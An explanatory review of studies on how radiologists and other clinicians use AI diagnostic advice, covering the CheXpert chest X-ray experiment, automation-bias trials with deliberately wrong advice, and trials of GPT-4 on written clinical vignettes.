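The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its only input is the image, and it gives a probability for each finding on a list, such as fluid around the lung. Before they began, the radiologists read about its accuracy, looked at 50 example cases with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

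They then read X-rays under four conditions:

- the image alone
- the image with the AI's predictions
- the image with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results)
- the image with both

For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how probable she thought it was, and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, which differed in whether and when radiologists saw the same patient again. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 per condition, and never saw a patient twice. In the second, the 33 VinMec radiologists each read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without AI and then with it. Remembering the AI's predictions doesn't seem to have been a problem in the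 VinMec sessions, since radiologists moved towards a prediction when they could see it but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.

The teleradiology companies received between $7.50 and $13 per reading. Some of their radiologists, chosen at random, could also win a $120 bonus, and their chance of winning rose as the probabilities they gave got closer to the reference answers. The bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy.

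Many chest conditions have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. The experiment therefore measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York. The specialists read every case with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

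### Accuracy and reading time

The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a pale area where the lung should look dark) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI's AUC on these findings was 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists' scores. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided answer reached 0.88, so using both could do better than using the AI alone.

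The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer. If the panel said a finding was present and the radiologist gave it a 70% probability, the error was 0.30. The table shows how much each kind of information changed the average error, with standard errors in brackets.

| Information added | Distance from the panel's answer (0.226 with the image alone) | Distance from the AI's prediction (0.212) | Reading time (154 seconds) |
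|---|---|---|---|
| AI's predictions | +0.003 (0.004) | −0.040 (0.003) | +5.9 seconds |
| Clinical history | −0.009 (0.004) | −0.001 (0.002) | +8.1 seconds |

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to those predictions, but the radiologists were no more accurate and slightly slower. Seeing the patient's clinical history improved their accuracy, but only by 4%.

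The average effect is roughly zero because gains and losses cancel out. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction did better when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the prediction helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

The AI's measured performance depends on whose judgment serves as the reference. If the other participants' unaided readings replace the Mount Sinai panel, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists instead of 78%, and AI assistance makes radiologists slightly worse. That reference is somewhat biased against the AI, because a radiologist who follows the AI and departs from her colleagues' opinion counts as wrong even if the AI was right. Scoring against the panel's average probability, without converting it to a yes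 or no, shows a slight improvement with AI. The average effect of AI assistance is small in all of these versions, but the claim that the AI is better than most radiologists is less secure.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same data using all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions, and scored each answer as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Most of these findings are rare, so a reader who called every one absent would also score well.

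### The ideal reader

An ideal Bayesian is someone who revises a probability by exactly as much as new evidence justifies. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. She starts with the odds from her own reading and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the AI gives a prediction like this one when the finding is present than when it is absent. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists with her by fitting this equation:

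log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

An ideal Bayesian would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The best-fitting values for the radiologists were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

Radiologists also misjudged the likelihood ratio. The AI's prediction and the radiologist's estimate are based on the same image, so a shadow that raises her estimate will usually raise the AI's too. An ideal Bayesian allows for this by considering how surprising the AI's prediction is given what she has already seen. The radiologists' answers were closer to those from a calculation that treats the AI as an independent source.

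An example shows both errors. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, about the share in the experiment. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, which is odds of 1. (Starting at 50% simplifies the arithmetic because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so *d* drops out.) Now suppose the AI gives 40%. She should have expected a higher prediction for an image with this shadow, so 40% is mildly reassuring. But because 40% is well above 15%, it looks like evidence that the finding is present, with a likelihood ratio of (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.15/0.85), or 3.8. A prediction of 2% would be very reassuring. The correct ratios in the second row are invented, and the last row uses the weight of 0.26 from the experiment.

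| | AI gives 2% | AI gives 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio if the AI were independent of her | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| Correct likelihood ratio, given the shadow | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Ideal Bayesian's final probability | 5% | 44% |
| Final probability if she assumes independence but gives full weight | 10% | 79% |
| Final probability if she makes both errors | 36% | 59% |

When the AI gives 2%, the radiologist who makes both errors correctly lowers her probability, but by far too little. When it gives 40%, she raises her probability when she should lower it slightly. In the experiment, radiologists likewise raised their probabilities on average after seeing AI predictions between 20% and 60%, whereas the ideal Bayesian would have lowered them.

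Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI can't by itself make a radiologist's decision worse if she weighs her own evidence correctly, because she never moves past the right answer. Treating the AI's prediction and her own reading as independent, however, can make it worse. The researchers estimate that this assumption pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases their error grew by 0.042 with AI. In another 52.4%, it pointed them in the right direction but could make them overshoot, and the error grew by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, it neither misdirected them nor made them overshoot, and the error shrank by 0.095. Weighted by their shares, these changes average almost exactly zero.

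Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. In the example, giving the AI's prediction full weight improves the radiologist's answer when the prediction is 2% (from 36% to 10%, when 5% is right) but makes it much worse when the prediction is 40% (from 59% to 79%, when 44% is right). Radiologists would also have to learn when a prediction adds information to their own reading.

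This account fitted better than the two alternatives the researchers tested, but they hadn't specified the comparison before seeing the data. They also leave open whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from a wrong idea of what information the AI's predictions contain. They did test one rival explanation, that radiologists raise their estimates when the AI rates a finding as likely but never lower them, perhaps for fear of being blamed for a missed diagnosis. But radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI rated a finding as very unlikely. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports underweighting, in a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations.

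### Who gains from the AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 of the same radiologists to study which of them the AI helped. On an error scale of 0 to 100, the AI's effect on individual radiologists across the 15 findings ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3. Their unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Part of the variation in the AI's effect is due to chance, because each radiologist read a limited number of patients. After a statistical correction for this, the half who benefited most from AI improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

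It would be useful to know in advance which radiologists belong to which half. Yu and colleagues tested years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, and none of them predicted the effect of AI assistance, alone or together. Unaided skill didn't predict it either, which is surprising because weaker readers have more room to improve.

Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another. If both are measured on the same patients, a radiologist who does badly on her unaided cases by chance will look weak, and when she returns to her usual performance with the AI, the AI will appear to have helped her. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same patients for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add roughly 0.3 points of benefit. With separate patients, they could not distinguish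 the relationship from zero. Other studies that report the largest gains among the weakest clinicians are worth checking for the same mistake.

Martin has since qualified this finding. Using all 227 radiologists, he looked at skill together with calibration, defined as how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches her accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate gained more from AI, and among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more. The second result makes sense, because someone who knows how often she is wrong should be better at deciding when to take advice. But the differences are small (0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for a typical difference in either trait), and the one for calibration loses statistical significance under some other reasonable ways of measuring it. A hospital couldn't use either trait to decide who should have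 the tool. Yu and colleagues suggest first testing each radiologist with the tool on representative cases, although measuring effects this small in one person would take many cases.

The size of the AI's error affected radiologists' performance more than anything about the radiologists themselves. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's probability, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. The prediction was off by more than 80 points in 371 readings, all of them false alarms, and in those readings radiologists got worse by 17 points.

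### Radiologists who use a tool for two years

The experiment can't show whether radiologists learn to use an AI better over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The share of flagged clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

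This could mean that the radiologists had been giving the tool too little weight and learned to trust it, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which. Patient mortality didn't change, which is some reassurance, but it depends on many other things and might not reveal a modest rise in wrong diagnoses. Individual radiologists differed by much more than the average change, with some rejecting half of the tool's positive findings and others accepting nearly all. They can't all have been using it well, unless their patients were very different.

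### Giving each case to the AI or to the radiologist

If radiologists combine their own reading with the AI's so poorly, one response is to stop asking them to combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to divide cases. The AI's prediction for each patient determines whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides alone, or a radiologist decides after seeing the prediction. The best choice depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs compared with a radiologist's reading, which costs about $10.

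For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100, but a missed diagnosis in a sick patient surely costs more. When the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases and read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI takes the cases where it is confident that the finding is absent, because it was more accurate alone on those than radiologists who could see its prediction. Radiologists take the cases where it is uncertain, because they did better than the AI on those and its prediction only misled them. The most accurate division of cases reduces errors and saves $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read everything unaided. An ideal Bayesian would also leave some cases to the AI, but would see its prediction in the others.

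This is the strongest evidence for letting AI act alone on some chest X-rays. The argument holds if there is a recognisable group of cases in which a radiologist adds cost without improving accuracy, even if the AI is no better than radiologists in general.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, one of the experiment's authors, and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued more broadly for giving AI and radiologists separate roles in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, describes three arrangements. In one, the AI does the early work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image. In another, the radiologist makes the diagnosis and the AI drafts the report. In the third, much as in the calculation above, some cases go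 to the AI, some to the radiologist and some to both. In Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Rajpurkar and Topol say that combining their work in one process risks both automation neglect and automation bias. They don't want full automation, and they ask for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes before hospitals adopt any of the three arrangements.

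Their caution is sensible because Agarwal and colleagues used an experiment in which cases weren't divided between radiologists and AI to calculate the benefits of dividing them. Radiologists read the usual mixture of easy and difficult X-rays. If the AI took the easy ones, a radiologist would know that the AI was uncertain about every case she received, and she might read the X-rays differently even without seeing its predictions.

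A hospital could also use the AI on every case without asking radiologists to weigh its advice. The radiologist would give her probability first, and a formula would combine it with the AI's. This is roughly how the researchers got an AUC of 0.88. They warn that radiologists might adjust their answers once they knew how the formula would use them. A hospital that has to keep a radiologist on every case could instead show her the AI's prediction only when it predicts with high confidence that a finding is absent, because seeing the prediction clearly helped in those cases.

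### Objections to letting the AI decide alone

One objection is that the AI in the experiment saw only the image, not the patient's clinical history. An opacity on an X-ray may be pus, other fluid or blood, and knowing whether the patient has had a persistent cough helps a radiologist tell which. Without the cough, pneumonia becomes less likely and cancer more likely. The experiment supports this objection, since the history made radiologists more accurate, but only by 4%. The objection also applies mainly to AI that reads only images. Privacy law has made it hard for developers to get clinical histories for training, but a model that could read them would lose much of this disadvantage. Rajpurkar says in RSNA's release that he is waiting for general medical systems that can do a senior resident's range of tasks, and that "we're not there yet".

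**Rare and unlisted findings.** It may be fine for an AI to rule out airspace opacity when the patient's doctor asked only about that, but a radiologist reading the same X-ray might also notice a broken rib. The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues treats one finding at a time, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI can clear a whole image. The AI was also much better at some findings than others, beating 89% of radiologists on atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) but only 49% on fractures and 43% on pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and can quickly become an emergency. The sample of 324 patients is also too small to find rare failures, since an error that affects one patient in 500 would more likely than not be absent from it.

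A radiologist who reads every case is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI clears an X-ray by itself and is confidently wrong, nobody looks again. A second look helps only when the radiologist notices something the AI missed, and the experiment suggests that this happens. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, unaided radiologists gave higher probabilities when the finding was present than when it was absent, so they were picking up information that the predictions didn't capture. The AI shouldn't act alone until someone has counted how many of its confident all-clears a radiologist would have corrected, and how serious those cases were. The expert panel can't fully settle this, because its members looked at the same X-rays and may have missed the same things.

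*Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors, and warns of over-reliance. Over-reliance is worth worrying about, but it is an odd reason to prefer teammates, because a radiologist can defer to an AI's opinion only after seeing it.

**Liability.** When a radiologist signs every report, who made the decision is fairly clear. If an AI clears an X-ray on its own and the patient turns out to have cancer, the hospital, the developer and whoever set the cut-off might each blame the others. This doesn't show that patients would be less safe, but a hospital may reasonably refuse to use the AI this way until it knows who would be responsible. Liability also affects radiologists who only take advice from an AI. Nobody could sue a radiologist in the experiment for dismissing a correct warning, but in a hospital the warning stays on record, so she may be more reluctant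 to dismiss it. The underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues measured could therefore be smaller in practice, or even reversed.

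## Deliberately wrong advice: experiments on automation bias

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists on average gave the AI's predictions too little weight, yet their answers got much worse in the few hundred readings where the AI was badly wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, causes harm in readings like those. An accurate tool rarely produces them, so researchers usually supply the wrong advice themselves. They take cases with a known diagnosis, attach correct advice to some and incorrect advice to others, and count how often clinicians follow the incorrect advice.

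### Why researchers plant the errors

Over-reliance can only show up when the tool is wrong and the clinician would have been right without it. In the earlier example of a clinician with 80% accuracy and a tool with 90%, that was 8% of cases. If clinicians accept the wrong advice in 30% of those cases, a researcher needs about 80 of them to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1²), and therefore about 1,000 readings. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, the researcher needs about 5,000. These cases are even rarer in breast screening. At five cancers per 1,000 women, software that misses one cancer in ten does so once in every 2,000 mammograms.

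If the researcher makes the advice wrong in a quarter of cases instead, she gets her 80 from about 400 readings, which 50 clinicians can supply by reading eight cases each. (She needs somewhat more in practice, because readings by the same clinician or of the same case aren't independent.)

Planting errors also allows a fairer comparison. A tool's naturally occurring errors tend to fall on difficult cases, where clinicians would often do badly anyway. If researchers assign the wrong advice at random, some doctors see an X-ray with correct advice and others see the same X-ray with incorrect advice, so the difference between their answers is due to the advice. However, that difference combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of incorrect advice. To separate the two, the experiment also needs cases with no advice.

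### A biased model and its heatmaps

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues included such cases in an experiment that *JAMA* published in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician worked through nine online vignettes (written patient cases) about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood or enough carbon dioxide out. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged whether the patient had each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways).

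The first two vignettes came without AI and set the baseline. The next six came with an AI model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some predictions came from a standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to recognise age from the X-ray, and presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia.

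The researchers also randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction, in the form of a heatmap laid over the X-ray, while the other 231 saw only the prediction. The standard model's heatmaps highlighted relevant parts of the lungs, while the age-based model's highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. An attentive clinician therefore had a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong.

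Unaided, the clinicians made 73% of their judgements correctly. With AI their accuracy was:

| Source of the predictions | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (up 2.9 points) | 77.4% (up 4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (down 11.3 points) | 63.9% (down 9.1 points) |

Clinicians lost eleven points when they used the biased model. Heatmaps reduced that loss by about two points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians accepting diagnoses that the patient didn't have.

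Practice or fatigue could explain some of the change from baseline, because the unaided vignettes always came first. They are much less likely to explain the 14-point gap between the standard and the biased predictions, since both kinds appeared among the same six vignettes.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. One reason they didn't may be that few knew to check for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that an AI model could be systematically biased. A heatmap highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, but the clinician has to judge whether the model should have relied on them. A clinician who has never heard of a model using age as a shortcut might assume that the highlighted bones showed something she couldn't see.

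### Wrong advice from an AI or from a colleague

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors treat wrong advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. The researchers asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short history. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight, chosen at random for each doctor. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

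Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Surveys of clinicians' trust in a tool may therefore be a poor predictor of how often they will follow its advice.

Both groups were much more accurate with correct advice than with incorrect advice, by 40 percentage points for the radiologists and 38 for the other doctors. The radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 62%, as calculated from the shares the paper gives for individual doctors. These aren't quite rates of over-reliance, because the experiment had no unaided condition and some doctors would have reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. Wrong advice lowered accuracy a lot on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors are known to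 miss abnormalities. The scoring was lenient, because a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if her own was wrong too.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong diagnoses, as 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors did. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected both. Two cases per doctor are too few to show that some doctors are gullible and others are careful. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, which is close to what happened. For the other doctors, a 62.5% chance would give 39% and 14%. The researchers also found no characteristic, including years of experience, that predicted susceptibility.

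### Experience and attention in mammography

Experience did matter in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct (Physician's Weekly, 2023), which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

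| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a trial of a tool that was nearly always right would have found little difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The test required the exact category, and neighbouring categories can lead to the same care (the two lowest both mean routine screening), so this result doesn't mean they would have missed half the cancers.

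Another mammography experiment recorded where the radiologists looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. They were also less likely to look directly at the cancer, and spent less time looking at it when they did. This suggests that some over-reliance happens before radiologists weigh any evidence, because they search less. It also fits the older finding that radiologists using computer-aided detection were more likely to dismiss a visible lesion if the software had not marked it.

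### Time pressure and a model's own mistakes

Some researchers use a model's real errors instead of planting false advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants first made their estimates without AI. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI's estimates shown. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers had trained the AI on images from one collection and used it on images from that collection and two others. Its estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

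The participants' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after the AI gave wrong advice. In 29 readings, correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one.

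The 7% rate is not directly comparable with the 50% of wrong diagnoses that Gaube's radiologists accepted, because the two figures have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all readings, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI contradicted a correct first answer in a fifth of the readings, for example, participants abandoned their answer in 34% of those. The same caution applies to the range of 6% to 11% that they cite from earlier studies in other specialties.

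Some of the 38 changes may also be unrelated to the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day and 23% two weeks later has crossed the threshold without any help. A second round without AI would have shown how often this happens.

The on-screen countdown didn't make automation bias more frequent, with 19 instances in each condition. But when participants showed this bias, their estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (28 percentage points) than without it (19 points). Participants' average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. The difference in the size of the errors is much less certain because it rests on 19 readings per condition. In practice, time pressure usually comes from a long list of waiting cases, which may affect people differently from a clock on the screen.

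### Errors in a language model's recommendations

A chatbot gives its advice in fluent prose, which may make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive than a wrong number. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to check the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

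Three assessors, who didn't know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnoses, the reasoning behind them and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

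These averages probably understate what a wrong recommendation did, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the physicians did equally well on the sound ones, they lost about 28 points on each vignette with an error. On the other hand, the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so part of the loss is simply the absence of good advice. (Trials of language models with their ordinary output ask a different question, whether physicians do better with the model than without it.)

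### Remedies and how they have fared

Heatmaps have a poor record of exposing AI errors, though they may help a little when the AI is right, as they did in the retinal experiment by Taly and colleagues. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the extra gain from the heatmap wasn't statistically significant. The same review includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as easy to understand and trustworthy. Trust is the wrong goal, because an explanation does harm if it makes clinicians trust the tool more when it is wrong. Jabbour's team suggests that text might work better than images, and vignette experiments with language models that write out their reasoning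 give that idea some support.

*Displayed confidence.* Gaube and colleagues found that doctors felt less sure of diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. They suggest that displaying a tool's uncertainty could strengthen such doubts. A second trial with trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is well designed to test this. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which contained errors in three of six vignettes, but only one group also saw warnings. According to DecenTrialz's entry for the trial, the warnings were a figure for the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Since both groups faced the same errors, any difference between them must come from the warnings or chance, though the design can't show which of the two warnings matters.

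A confidence signal can only help if it is lower when the tool is wrong. An AI that reports high confidence when it is wrong would show a reassuring colour when the clinician most needs a warning. Clinicians can also misread the signal. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists mistook the AI's uncertain probabilities for evidence of disease.

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the advice has at least searched the image herself. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors normally ask a colleague only after looking at the case, and suggest that software should likewise give advice on request. But people who have already formed an opinion still move towards the advice. The pathologists had answered alone two weeks earlier, yet when they answered with AI, they gave its estimate nearly as much weight as their own first answer (0.44 against 0.55). Rosbach and colleagues also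 cite a study in which general practitioners moved a little over half way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Moving half way is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as oneself, so these figures alone don't prove over-reliance. Consulting ChatGPT was optional in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, but that didn't prevent harm. Answering first may also make clinicians slower to accept correct advice.

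Twenty hours of training didn't eliminate automation bias among the physicians in Pakistan. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Gaube and colleagues propose having clinicians practice on cases selected to show where a particular tool succeeds and fails. That seems more promising than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because clinicians who only become more suspicious will reject more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice. A test of any remedy should therefore report how it affects clinicians' responses to both kinds of advice.

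### Planted errors and real ones

The main objection to these experiments is that their errors aren't like the errors clinicians meet at work. They are certainly more frequent. Gaube and colleagues gave wrong advice in 25% of cases, Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the later mammograms, and Qazi and colleagues in 50% of cases. Participants who catch one mistake may start checking everything, so the experiments may underestimate how readily clinicians would follow a tool that is wrong once a month. They may also overestimate it, because people filling in an online survey have no patient to harm and may accept advice that they would check on a ward.

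Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Gaube and colleagues had six other radiologists confirm that the planted diagnoses were plausible. According to the registry entry on MedPath, Qazi and colleagues aimed for errors that were subtle but that a trained doctor could identify. Real tools make some absurd mistakes that any clinician would reject, and some mistakes on cases so hard that the clinician would have been wrong anyway. Neither kind causes much over-reliance. Researchers can avoid inventing errors by choosing cases on which a tool really fails. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a Japanese trial with 22 physicians, the AI's own list of ten possible diagnoses lacked the correct one in 8 of 16 vignettes. This makes the errors realistic, but they are still far too common.

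These experiments measure susceptibility, meaning how likely a clinician is to go wrong when the advice is wrong. The rate of harm is this likelihood multiplied by how often the tool contradicts a clinician who would have been right, which only data from practice can show. If clinicians give way half the time, a tool that contradicts correct judgments in 20% of cases causes errors in 10% of decisions, while one that does so in 1% of cases causes errors in 0.5%.

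Jabbour's results give a rough estimate of how often an AI could give bad advice before it did more harm than good. Clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 points with the standard model and fell 11.3 points with the biased one. If a share *p* of predictions were like the biased model's, the gains and losses would cancel when 2.9(1 − *p*) = 11.3*p*, so *p* is about 20%. Testing would easily detect a tool that behaved this badly in one case out of five, so a reasonably well-tested tool should help on average.

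An average over all patients can hide a model's bias, because the errors it causes are concentrated in particular groups. For example, a model might rate pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80 but perform normally for other patients. If one patient in ten is over 80, the hospital's overall accuracy could still improve by about 1.5 percentage points, even though clinicians would diagnose the oldest patients much less accurately than they would without the model.

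## Language models as diagnostic advisers: trials on written cases

Experiments with planted errors measure how much damage bad advice does. Other trials compare physicians who can consult a chatbot, which gives its ordinary mix of good and bad advice, with physicians who have only their usual resources. The chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write an answer to whatever the user types. Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The trials are still useful as evidence about physicians and about how to run such a test.

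### GPT-4 as an extra resource

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians in general specialties, about half still in training. Half of the 50 could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. The others could use their usual resources but no language models. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes.

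The cases came from a set of 105, based on real patients, that researchers had used in the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so they couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data. The team also replaced terms that would give the answer away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash.

For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to then scored the answers. A later trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused this rubric and gives its total as 19 points, which implies the following split:

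| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that speak against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Twelve of the 19 points are for findings. A physician who got every diagnosis and next step right but wrote nothing about the evidence would score 37%. The rubric therefore measures how well someone explains their reasoning, and a score of 76% doesn't mean that 76% of diagnoses were correct.

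The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), or less than half a point on the 19-point scale. The trial didn't establish a benefit or rule out a moderate one. Goh and colleagues had planned it to detect a difference of 8 points, and a true gain of 5 would fit the data quite well. The result for the most likely diagnosis alone was just as uncertain. The odds of getting it right were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.7 to 2.8).

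### The model by itself

The trial became well known for a secondary result. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same six cases, three times each, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

The interval is so wide because there were only six cases. Running the model three times on each case gives 18 answers, but a model that handles a case well once will probably do so again, so the extra runs add little information. A different set of six cases might have produced quite a different gap.

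GPT-4 also received each case as a finished text, after clinicians had questioned and examined the patient, ordered the first tests and summarised what mattered. Goh and colleagues say the result doesn't justify diagnosis without a physician, partly because the trial didn't test interviewing patients or collecting data.

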